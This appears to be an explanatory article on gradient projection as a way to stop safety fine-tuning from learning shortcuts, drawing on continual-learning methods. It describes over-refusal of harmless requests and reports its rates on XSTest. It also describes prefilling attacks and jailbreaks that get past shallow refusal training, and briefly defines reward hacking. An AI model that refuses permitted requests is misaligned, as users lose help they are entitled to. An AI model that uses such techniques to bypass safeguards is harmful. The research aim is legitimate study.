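# Gradient projection in safety fine-tuning: can it keep training from taking shortcuts?

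## Safety fine-tuning, shortcuts and projection explained

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an AI model to make its behaviour safer, for instance so that a chatbot refuses to help with a burglary. Gradient projection restricts this training by removing chosen directions, at every step, from the change that training would otherwise make to the model. Its use in safety fine-tuning builds on earlier methods that let a neural network learn a new task without forgetting old ones. More recently, some researchers have applied it to the problem of shortcuts, which are easy ways of getting a good training score that trainers did not intend but models often find.

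### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainers asked for. For example, if the training data pair a question about burglary with a refusal, and the model gives that refusal a low probability, the loss is high.

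The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Read together, the numbers describe a direction in a space with as many dimensions as the model has parameters, and the loss rises fastest in that direction. Training therefore steps the opposite way:

θ ← θ − ηg

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The step, −ηg, is called the parameter update. Training repeats this step many times on fresh batches of examples. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, regardless of how the model arrives at its answers.

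Developers usually combine three methods, which *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists as the standard parts of current fine-tuning:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests together with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. For safety, the examples are mostly harmful requests with refusals.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses pairs of answers to the same request. It raises the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected.
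- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores each with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a fixed rule or from a second model trained on human rankings. The loss is then the reward with its sign reversed.

The reward in reinforcement learning is a stand-in for what the trainers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this measurable stand-in the proxy reward and distinguishes it from the true reward, which training cannot measure. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. To guard against this, trainers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near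 the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and DPO has the same limit built into its loss.

Fine-tuning also has side effects. One is the alignment tax, the general ability that a model loses through safety training. For example, scores on some public language tests fell during preference training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Another is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data starts to behave badly more broadly.

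Many fine-tuning runs leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, a table of parameters. LoRA keeps W fixed, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only B and A. The rank of the addition is the number of independent directions in which it can act, and is at most the width of B, which equals the height of A. In GPT-3, a square weight matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 addition to it needs only 49,152. Hu and colleagues found that a rank as low as one or two could be enough. LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but training determines which ones, whereas in gradient projection the researchers choose them.

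### Shortcuts and intended mechanisms

The standard account of shortcuts comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the network could not have inferred from its data which rule the experimenters intended, because both fit every training picture.

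Safety training can run into the same ambiguity. Suppose trainers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses them all. The model may have become better at judging what a request is for, or it may have learned to refuse anything that contains a word like "bomb", "poison" or "kill". If every harmful request in the training data contains such a word, these two models give the same refusals and have the same loss. They differ on a harmless question such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", which the second model would refuse, and on a harmful request in mild language, which it would answer.

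Judging the request is the intended mechanism, the internal computation that the trainers want to produce the good behaviour. Reacting to the word is a shortcut, a change that improves the training score without producing the behaviour the trainers meant to teach. It therefore fails when conditions change. The example is simplified but plausible. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) raised refusal rates in eight language models by adding a single irrelevant alarming word to a prompt.

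An obvious remedy is to add harmless questions about killing programs, each with a helpful answer, so that the word rule has a higher loss than the intended mechanism. But this works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and the training data can contain others. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces some refusals to wording as neutral as a request for help, which happened to appear in the harmful examples. Geirhos and colleagues argue that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. This is why researchers are interested in changing the training update itself.

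### Projection with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights. The first affects how the model uses the purpose of a request, and the second how it uses alarming words. On some batch of training examples the gradient is

g = (1, 3)

The loss is three times as sensitive to the second weight as to the first. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary step changes the first weight by −0.1 and the second by −0.3, so the step mostly trains the shortcut.

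To prevent this, write the shortcut direction as an arrow of length one, u = (0, 1). The amount of the gradient that lies along u is the inner product of the two, which comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up: 0 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3. The component of the gradient along the shortcut is therefore 3u = (0, 3). Subtracting it leaves

(1, 3) − (0, 3) = (1, 0)

The first weight moves exactly as before, and the second stays where it is.

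The shortened step still lowers the loss. For a very small step, the drop is roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the full gradient with the gradient actually used. The ordinary step lowers the loss by about 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1, and the projected step by about 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a tenth as much. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) prove the general result in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. The projected gradient is at right angles to the part that was removed, so its inner product with the full gradient equals its own squared length. This is positive unless projection removes the whole gradient, so a small enough step reduces the loss.

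A shortcut can involve more than one weight. If it moves both weights together, along the diagonal (1, 1), then the component of (1, 3) along that diagonal is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (−1, 1). The first weight now moves in the opposite direction from how it would move in ordinary training. Unlike freezing some of the weights, projection rules out a particular combination of changes while still allowing every weight to change in other combinations.

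### The general formula

In a real model there are usually several directions to remove. All the directions that result from combining them form a subspace, and the rank of the subspace is the number of independent directions in it. The projected gradient is

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

and the update becomes θ ← θ − ηg̃. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the rule in this form in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. If the model has d parameters and the subspace has rank k, then g is a list of d numbers and U is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column of U is one direction of length one, at right angles to all the other columns. Uᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. The product Uᵀg consists of k numbers, the amounts of the gradient that lie along each direction. Multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a list of d numbers, the part of the gradient inside the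 subspace, and the formula subtracts it. In the two-weight example U has the single column (0, 1), Uᵀg is 3, and g̃ is (1, 0).

The columns of U need to be at right angles because the formula would otherwise subtract any part they share twice. Sun and colleagues obtain U by computing one gradient on each of several small datasets, called the reference data. From each gradient they subtract whatever the earlier ones already cover. They drop the remainder if it is close to zero and otherwise rescale it to length one. The effect of projection depends on how well these few examples represent what the researchers care about.

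Some methods apply the same algebra to the inputs of a layer instead of to the whole list of parameters. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, multiply the change in each weight matrix by P = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Here the columns of U are patterns in the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The layer's response to any input in the subspace they span stays exactly what it was before fine-tuning. With LoRA, multiplying A by P after each step is enough.

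### Protecting, blocking and confining

The subtraction is the same whatever the columns of U stand for. Its purpose depends on where they come from.

Projection can protect old abilities by keeping updates off the directions those abilities need. Researchers use it this way in continual learning, the study of how networks can learn one task after another. A network trained on something new tends to lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. To counter this, Farajtabar and colleagues removed from each new gradient the directions that would most change the network's predictions on earlier tasks. This restriction can reduce the network's plasticity, its remaining ability to learn new things. Sun and colleagues apply the idea to safety fine-tuning. Their reference data test general abilities such as reasoning and coding, and they remove the corresponding directions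 from the safety gradient to lower the alignment tax.

Blocking keeps updates out of the directions that a shortcut would use. Shin and colleagues apply it to models that answer questions about videos. During fine-tuning, these models learn to guess the answer from the wording of the question. The researchers run the original model on the questions without the videos, record which activation patterns the text alone produces, and prevent the update from responding to those patterns. In the refusal example, the equivalent would be to find the directions through which alarming words act and remove them from the update.

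Confining does the opposite and allows only directions learned from trusted data. In its plain form, it keeps U(Uᵀg) and discards the rest of the gradient. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train a model briefly on clean examples and extract the main directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of the gradient whose effect on the layer's output lies along those directions. They give more weight to directions that account for more of the change from clean training.

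With two weights, blocking the second axis and confining training to the first both yield (1, 0). In a large model, confining restricts training far more. If U has ten columns and the model has a billion parameters, blocking removes ten dimensions and leaves the rest open, while plain confining leaves only ten open. Blocking therefore depends on a complete list of forbidden directions, while confining depends on trusted data that is free of the shortcut and rich enough to teach the task.

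Projection used to protect old abilities succeeds if those abilities survive training, however the model acquired the new behaviour. The other two uses are meant to influence what the model learns, so preserving old abilities is not enough. Yet *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) stresses that projection changes only the route by which training lowers the loss, and leaves the loss unchanged. Any other shortcut that fits the training data therefore still fits equally well. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint does not determine where the displaced learning ends up. Image recognition offers a discouraging precedent. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that suppressing one shortcut made models rely more on others.

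The two-weight example worked only because its first weight was assumed to respond to the purpose of a request. If that weight had responded to the request's length instead, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that refuses long questions. The question for safety fine-tuning is therefore whether removing a direction leads the model to learn the intended mechanism or just a different shortcut.

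## Cheap changes that safety fine-tuning is known to make

Before researchers can block a shortcut, they need to know what it changes in the model. The best-documented one concerns how answers begin.

### The first few tokens of an answer

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing how answers start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call the result shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

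The researchers studied two versions of the open model Llama-2-7B: a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version with safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to open with "I cannot", that rate fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, so safety training only has to make the apology likely.

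In practice, safety fine-tuning seems to change little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of the chat and base versions of Llama and Google's Gemma-7B at each token in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty keeps small. In both models, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

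Testers can reveal this shortcut by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Llama's chat version almost never gave harmful answers when it wrote its own opening, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% of the time after forty. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. The example answers that people write do not begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so the reward never penalises what it would write after one.

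The gradient may also be weaker for later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives two reasons. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which the paper argues dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many parts of the loss. The evidence is indirect because it comes from the finished model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. Penalising the tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did during generation cut the success of prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2%, although most of these tokens were punctuation and formatting.

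*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Once an answer has started as a refusal, the base model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so there is little left to learn. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. An opening "I cannot" with a probability of 0.02 therefore produces a gradient of size 0.98, while a later token with a probability of 0.99 produces one of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the case where later tokens are almost certain. In the models they measured, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, which implies that the signal for later tokens is weaker but not negligible.

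Shallow alignment therefore depends mainly on token position. The same weights produce the first token and the fiftieth, so researchers cannot deepen a refusal by choosing which weights to train. They could compute the gradient from the opening tokens and project it out, but the model also learns to start refusing from that gradient. Qi and colleagues changed the data instead. They trained the chat model further on 256 harmful instructions, and half of the time the refusal began after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After this training, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 2.8% of the time, and prefilling forty succeeded 4.5% of the time.

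The model may not need to learn anything new about harm to do this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them deep into an answer. It reports that a simple linear classifier could separate harmful answers from harmless ones using the activations at those tokens, so the information was already present, but the model did not act on it.

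### Small changes to the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, looked for the effect of safety training in the weights. They trained a small network on an artificial language in which every prompt combined a task with an object. Whether a prompt was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They then trained the network to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token. They tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the bad answer.

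Next they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it, mainly in the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The difference, ΔW, was small. It produced large outputs for the activations of unsafe prompts and very little for those of safe ones. These outputs lay mostly in directions that the original weight matrix did not use, so unsafe prompts formed a separate cluster. To check that ΔW caused the refusals, the researchers added different multiples of it to the original weights. Larger multiples strengthened refusal and left behaviour on safe prompts largely unchanged.

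ΔW had little effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, because their activations resembled those of safe prompts. One type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a network trained with DPO.

Li and Kim (2024) also pointed to a small mechanism in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, where they proposed that safety training mostly teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing. When they removed 1.3% of the computing units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate of attacks rose from 10% to 66%, while the average score on tests of general ability fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%.

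Of all the changes in this section, ΔW looks most like a direction in parameter space. But a small change is not necessarily a shortcut. If a few directions were enough to recognise harmful requests reliably, trainers would want them. Projecting ΔW out of the update would remove the refusals along with their weaknesses. The artificial set-up also makes a small change more likely, because every refusal is the same token. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama models, but there they compared chat versions with base versions, which differ in much more than safety training.

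Later work suggests that no single mechanism is typical. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. They used activation patching to find the components behind refusal. This method copies a component's activations from one prompt into the processing of another and measures how much the output changes.

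In Llama, supervised fine-tuning had its largest effect in one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. With reasoning training, one MLP layer dominated, and with ORPO the effect was spread over several. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated under all three methods. In all three models, the directions separating harmful from harmless prompts were more similar between supervised fine-tuning and ORPO than between either method and reasoning training. The objective may not explain every difference, because ORPO needed pairs of answers and used fewer prompts. Still, a direction that researchers find after one kind of training may not be the right one to block in another.

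### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the shortcut most similar to the earlier example of a model that reacts to alarming words. The standard test for it, XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violent words with harmless targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and violence in video games. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions of the safe ones, made with small edits such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

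Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. With its original system prompt (the instructions placed before each conversation), Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the mistaken refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

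Newer models trained for research still refuse safe prompts. The table gives the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that models refused in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who counted refusals by matching stock phrases.

| Model | Base | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

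Models trained with ORPO were the best protected against a standard set of attacks, which succeeded against them at most 3.8% of the time, but these models also refused about a third of the safe prompts.

The wording of the training answers also affects how often a model refuses safe requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests with different answers. The model complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when the answers gave a stock refusal and then an explanation, 71% when they gave only the explanation, and 80% when that explanation named the specific harm. Compliance on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, stayed between 2% and 4% in all three cases, so a test of harmful requests alone would hardly have distinguished these models.

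A request's harmfulness still affects refusal more than its wording does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorts 480 prompts into four equal groups, by whether the request is harmful and whether it sounds alarming. In a statistical model, harmfulness multiplies the odds of refusal by about 170, and alarming wording multiplies them by about 9. The groups come from different datasets, so other differences in style may contribute. But the result suggests that models learn the intended response to harm together with the shortcut of responding to alarming wording, which makes it harder to remove only one of them.

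There is some evidence of a direction to remove. Zhang and colleagues found that different alarming words shift a model's activations at the end of the prompt in much the same way. In eight models, subtracting this shift undid 41% to 92% of the extra refusals that an irrelevant alarming word had caused. Adding it to ordinary prompts caused new refusals, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect.

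This direction lies in activation space, but a constraint on training has to act on the weights. The method that Shin and colleagues used on video models can connect the two, because it stops a layer's update from responding to chosen activation patterns. The right patterns are difficult to find here. Activations at the alarming word are mostly particular to that word and barely predict refusal, and the shared direction emerges only in later layers, at the end of the prompt. That direction also affects justified refusals. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in a prompt with a milder synonym, the models answered more harmless requests but also more harmful ones.

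Wording that is not alarming can also trigger over-refusal. Xue and colleagues removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples. Harmless requests that models refused had activations closer to those of the remaining text than harmless requests that models accepted did. Over-refusal is therefore a plausible target for blocking, but it probably does not correspond to a single direction.

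### Training against an internal detector

Training against an internal detector might change the activations it measures without changing the behaviour, a risk similar to reward hacking. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. Training against fixed probes left harmful behaviour largely in place. When the researchers kept updating the probes, versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that normally complied with harmful requests gave far fewer harmful answers, and Qwen3-14B became more honest.

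Harmfulness and dishonesty also stayed linearly detectable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, new linear probes trained afterwards scored 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The behaviour did not always improve as one might want. Llama, for example, answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. At most 1% of the responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals, and many were disrupted text.

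### How to tell whether the mechanism has changed

Every shortcut above can lower the rate of harmful answers, so a lower rate does not prove that a model has learned the intended mechanism. A difference in internal structure does not prove it either. Nguyen and colleagues found different mechanisms under different training objectives, yet eight of their nine safety-trained models refused at least 24% of the safe prompts in XSTest. They propose that a good refusal mechanism should be spread over many components, separable from general ability, and correctable through small edits. None of their methods achieved all three. A rule about alarming words could also have these properties, so even a model that had them might not have learned the intended mechanism.

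To test the claim, researchers first have to state what refusal should depend on. If it should depend on what a request would help someone do, it should change when the purpose changes but the wording stays similar, as in XSTest's pairs. It should stay the same when a harmful request uses milder words or the answer starts with a few harmful tokens. Some tests must involve shortcuts that weren't used to choose the projected directions, because otherwise a model that had switched to another shortcut could pass.

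These tests measure behaviour, and a claim about mechanisms also needs evidence from inside the model, which activation patching could provide. Researchers would look for activations that distinguish harmful from harmless requests with similar wording, and copy them from one prompt to another. If the intended mechanism is at work, copying these activations should switch the refusal on or off, while copying those that distinguish alarming from neutral wording should have little effect.

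Projection can slow training, and a model may over-refuse less simply because it has learned less from safety training. The projected model therefore needs to be compared with an unprojected model trained on the same data to a similar loss, and ideally also with a model trained with the same number of random directions removed. Small differences would still be weak evidence, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran the same trained Gemma model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

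## How gradient projection prevents forgetting

Success in continual learning is easier to measure than a change of mechanism, because researchers can just check whether a network still does its earlier tasks. The main methods all use the same calculation, but they differ in what they store from the old tasks and how strongly they protect those tasks.

### Why a step at right angles preserves the old loss

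Suppose a network has learned an old task, and a training step on a new task is about to change its parameters from θ to θ − ηu. Here η is the learning rate and u is the direction of the step before its sign is reversed. It may be the new task's gradient or a projected version of it. For a small step, the loss on the old task becomes approximately

L_old(θ − ηu) ≈ L_old(θ) − η(g_old · u)

where g_old is the gradient of the old loss and the dot stands for the inner product. If the inner product is positive, the old loss falls, so learning the new task also helps with the old one. If it is negative, the old loss rises and the network begins to forget. If u is at right angles to g_old, the inner product is zero and the old loss stays the same to first order. This means that the only remaining change is an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts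 it to about a quarter.

If the new task has the earlier two-weight gradient (1, 3) and the old task's gradient is (1, −1), their inner product is 1 − 3 = −2. An ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises the old loss by about 0.2. Removing the new gradient's component along (1, −1) leaves (2, 2), whose inner product with the old gradient is zero, so the projected step leaves the old loss nearly unchanged. The inner product of (2, 2) with the new gradient is 8, so the projected step still lowers the new loss by about 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary step.

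The calculation needs the old task's gradient, but in continual learning most or all of the old data is gone by the time the new task arrives. So each method has to save something in advance.

### Projecting only when tasks conflict

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) saved some of the old examples. Their method, which they introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, is known as GEM. At each step on a new task, GEM computes the new gradient g and uses the saved examples to compute a gradient g_k for each old task k. If none of the inner products g · g_k is negative, the step should not raise any old loss, and training uses g unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces g with the closest vector g̃ that satisfies

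g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

To find g̃, the computer only has to find one number per old task, because g̃ is always g plus a non-negative multiple of each old gradient. In an experiment with 20 tasks, that meant solving for at most 19 numbers instead of the 1.1 million entries of g̃, one for each parameter.

GEM changes the new gradient only when its inner product with the old gradient is negative. If the old gradient is (1, 1) and the new one is (1, 3), their inner product is 4, so GEM leaves the new gradient unchanged, and the step helps both tasks. Removing the whole component along (1, 1) would leave (−1, 1) and lose the improvement on the old task and most of the progress on the new one.

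To measure forgetting, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer as a task's accuracy at the end of training minus its accuracy just after the network learned it, averaged over the old tasks. A negative value means forgetting. In Permuted MNIST, one of their benchmarks, each task is to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels have been shuffled in a fixed order specific to that task. After 20 tasks, GEM had an average accuracy of 82.6% and a backward transfer of +2.5 percentage points, compared with 60.2% and −19.8 points for ordinary training.

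GEM needed a lot of old data for this. It could save up to 5,120 examples, and the 20 tasks had only 20,000 training examples in total. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, average accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 saved examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

GEM is also slow, because it computes a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) simplified it in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from all the saved examples and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, the update uses

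g̃ = g − [(g · g_ref) / (g_ref · g_ref)] g_ref

and otherwise it uses g. With g = (1, 3) and g_ref = (1, −1), the fraction is −2/2 = −1, and the formula gives (2, 2), as before.

The averaging weakens the protection, because A-GEM accepts a step that raises the loss on one old task if it lowers the loss on the others by more. Chaudhry and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell on the worst-affected CIFAR-100 task. On the saved examples, it fell 5 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On new test images, it fell 14 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM, so GEM's stricter rule mostly protected accuracy on the saved examples.

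A-GEM and GEM had similar average results. On 17 CIFAR-100 tasks, A-GEM reached 62.3% and GEM 61.2%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training and 68.3% for a network trained on all the tasks together. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but the training times they list differ by a factor of 7 on Permuted MNIST and 12 on CIFAR-100.

### Storing gradients instead of examples

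Keeping old examples may be impossible if they are private. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), the method of Farajtabar and colleagues, stores gradients instead. It does not use the gradient of the loss, because that almost vanishes once the network is nearly certain of the right class, as with the refusal token in the earlier example. Even then, a change to the network's parameters could still spoil its answer.

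OGD therefore stores the gradient of the network's output. In the version Farajtabar and colleagues used for their experiments, that output is the raw score of the correct class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. At the end of each task, OGD computes this gradient for a sample of examples, usually 200, and stores the part of each gradient that the directions already stored don't cover. During later tasks, it projects the stored directions out of every new gradient.

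To first order, this constraint keeps the score of the correct class on a stored example from falling or rising, so OGD rules out the improvements on old tasks that GEM allows. The scores of the other classes can still change, so the network's answer could change if one of them overtook the correct class. Storing gradients for every class would constrain those scores too, but Farajtabar and colleagues found that it worked slightly less well and used more memory. OGD also depends on the parameters staying close to their values at the time the gradients were computed.

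On five Permuted MNIST tasks, OGD ended with 79.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 85.5% for A-GEM. Average accuracy over all five tasks was 88.4% for OGD, 79.6% for ordinary training and 89.4% for A-GEM. OGD did as well as ordinary training on the last task, with 92.4%, so protecting the old tasks did not visibly impair learning of new ones over this short sequence.

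### Storing the inputs of each layer

In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) found a more compact way to describe what an old task needs. Their method, GPM, relies on the form that the gradient takes inside a layer. For a single example with input x, the gradient with respect to the layer's weight matrix W is

δxᵀ

where δ is the error signal that comes back from the later layers. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x. Training on new inputs therefore changes the layer's response to an old input only if the old input overlaps with the new ones. If they are at right angles, the response stays the same even without projection.

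A layer that takes two numbers and outputs one shows how projection handles the overlap. Suppose its weights are (2, 1), the old input is (1, 0) and the new input is (0.6, 0.8). The layer outputs 2 for both inputs, which is correct for the old one, but the new one should give 3. The error on the new input is 2 − 3 = −1, so with a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is −1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −0.8).

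An ordinary step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (2.6, 1.8). This makes the new output correct but raises the old one to 2.6. Projection removes the part of the gradient that lies along the old input. That leaves (0, −0.8), so the first weight stays at 2 and the second grows.

| | Weights | Output for old input | Output for new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
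| After one ordinary step | (2.6, 1.8) | 2.6 | 3 |
| After one projected step | (2, 1.8) | 2 | 2.64 |
| After projected training | (2, 2.25) | 2 | 3 |

Projected training takes more steps, but it also ends with the correct new output. The old output stays at exactly 2 throughout training at any step size, because it depends only on the first weight, which projection leaves unchanged. In general, if the total change ΔW satisfies ΔWx_old = 0, then (W + ΔW)x_old equals Wx_old exactly.

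The result extends to deep networks. If the first layer gives the same output as before, the second layer receives the same input, and so on up to the final output. This holds only if the network's other adjustable parts stay fixed. Saha and colleagues used layers without bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output, and after the first task they stopped training the parameters that rescale activations.

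A real task has thousands of inputs that point in many directions, so GPM stores only the main ones. It finds them at the end of each task, separately for each layer:

1. Run a small sample of training examples through the network, between 100 and 300 in the experiments, and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds a set of directions at right angles to one another and ranks them by how much of the inputs' total squared length, or energy, lies along each.
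3. Keep the smallest number of top-ranked directions whose combined share of the energy reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, if four directions hold 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the energy, a threshold of 95% keeps the first two and a threshold of 97% keeps the first three. After each later task, GPM subtracts the part of the inputs that the stored directions already cover, then adds just enough new directions to reach the threshold. During training, it multiplies each layer's gradient by I − MMᵀ, where the columns of M are the stored directions. Shin and colleagues use the same projection for video models.

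The threshold makes the protection approximate again, because old inputs usually have small components outside the stored directions. Saha and colleagues found that the resulting changes in the layers' outputs became smaller as the threshold rose. They used thresholds between 95% and 100%. But a higher threshold also leaves fewer directions for learning new tasks.

### Memory and accuracy

In the example with one output, OGD and GPM would store the same direction, because the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself. The two methods differ greatly in larger networks. In a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, which has 10,000 weights, a GPM direction consists of 100 numbers and rules out 100 independent changes to the layer, one for each output. An OGD direction has an entry for every weight in the network but rules out only a single combination of changes.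 Each stored direction therefore takes much less memory in GPM and constrains training much more.

| Method | What it stores | When it projects | What limits its memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Old examples | When the step would harm any old task | Number of examples, plus one gradient per old task during training |
| A-GEM | Old examples | When the step would raise the average old loss | Number of examples, plus one gradient during training |
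| OGD | Gradients of old outputs | At every step | Number of stored gradients times number of parameters |
| GPM | Main directions of each layer's inputs | At every step | Square of each layer's input size |

Saha and colleagues compared all four on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, using a network with about 89,000 weights. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, or nearly 180 million numbers in total. GEM and A-GEM kept 1,000 pictures, or 784,000 numbers. GPM needed about 440,000 numbers. The difference would matter even more in a language model. With seven billion parameters at four bytes each, a single OGD gradient takes up 28 gigabytes, while GPM's directions for a square layer never need more space than the layer's own weights.

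The next table gives the results, with changes measured as backward transfer in percentage points. Replay means that the network simply kept training on saved examples along with the new ones.

| Method | Accuracy, one pass (%) | Change on old tasks | Accuracy, five passes (%) | Change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 85.2 | −6 | 82.6 | −14 |
| GEM | 88.7 | −7 | 83.4 | −15 |
| A-GEM | 87.8 | −8 | 83.6 | −14 |
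| Replay | 90.6 | −5 | 87.2 | −11 |
| GPM | 91.7 | −3 | 93.9 | −3 |
| All tasks together | 95.2 | | 96.7 | |

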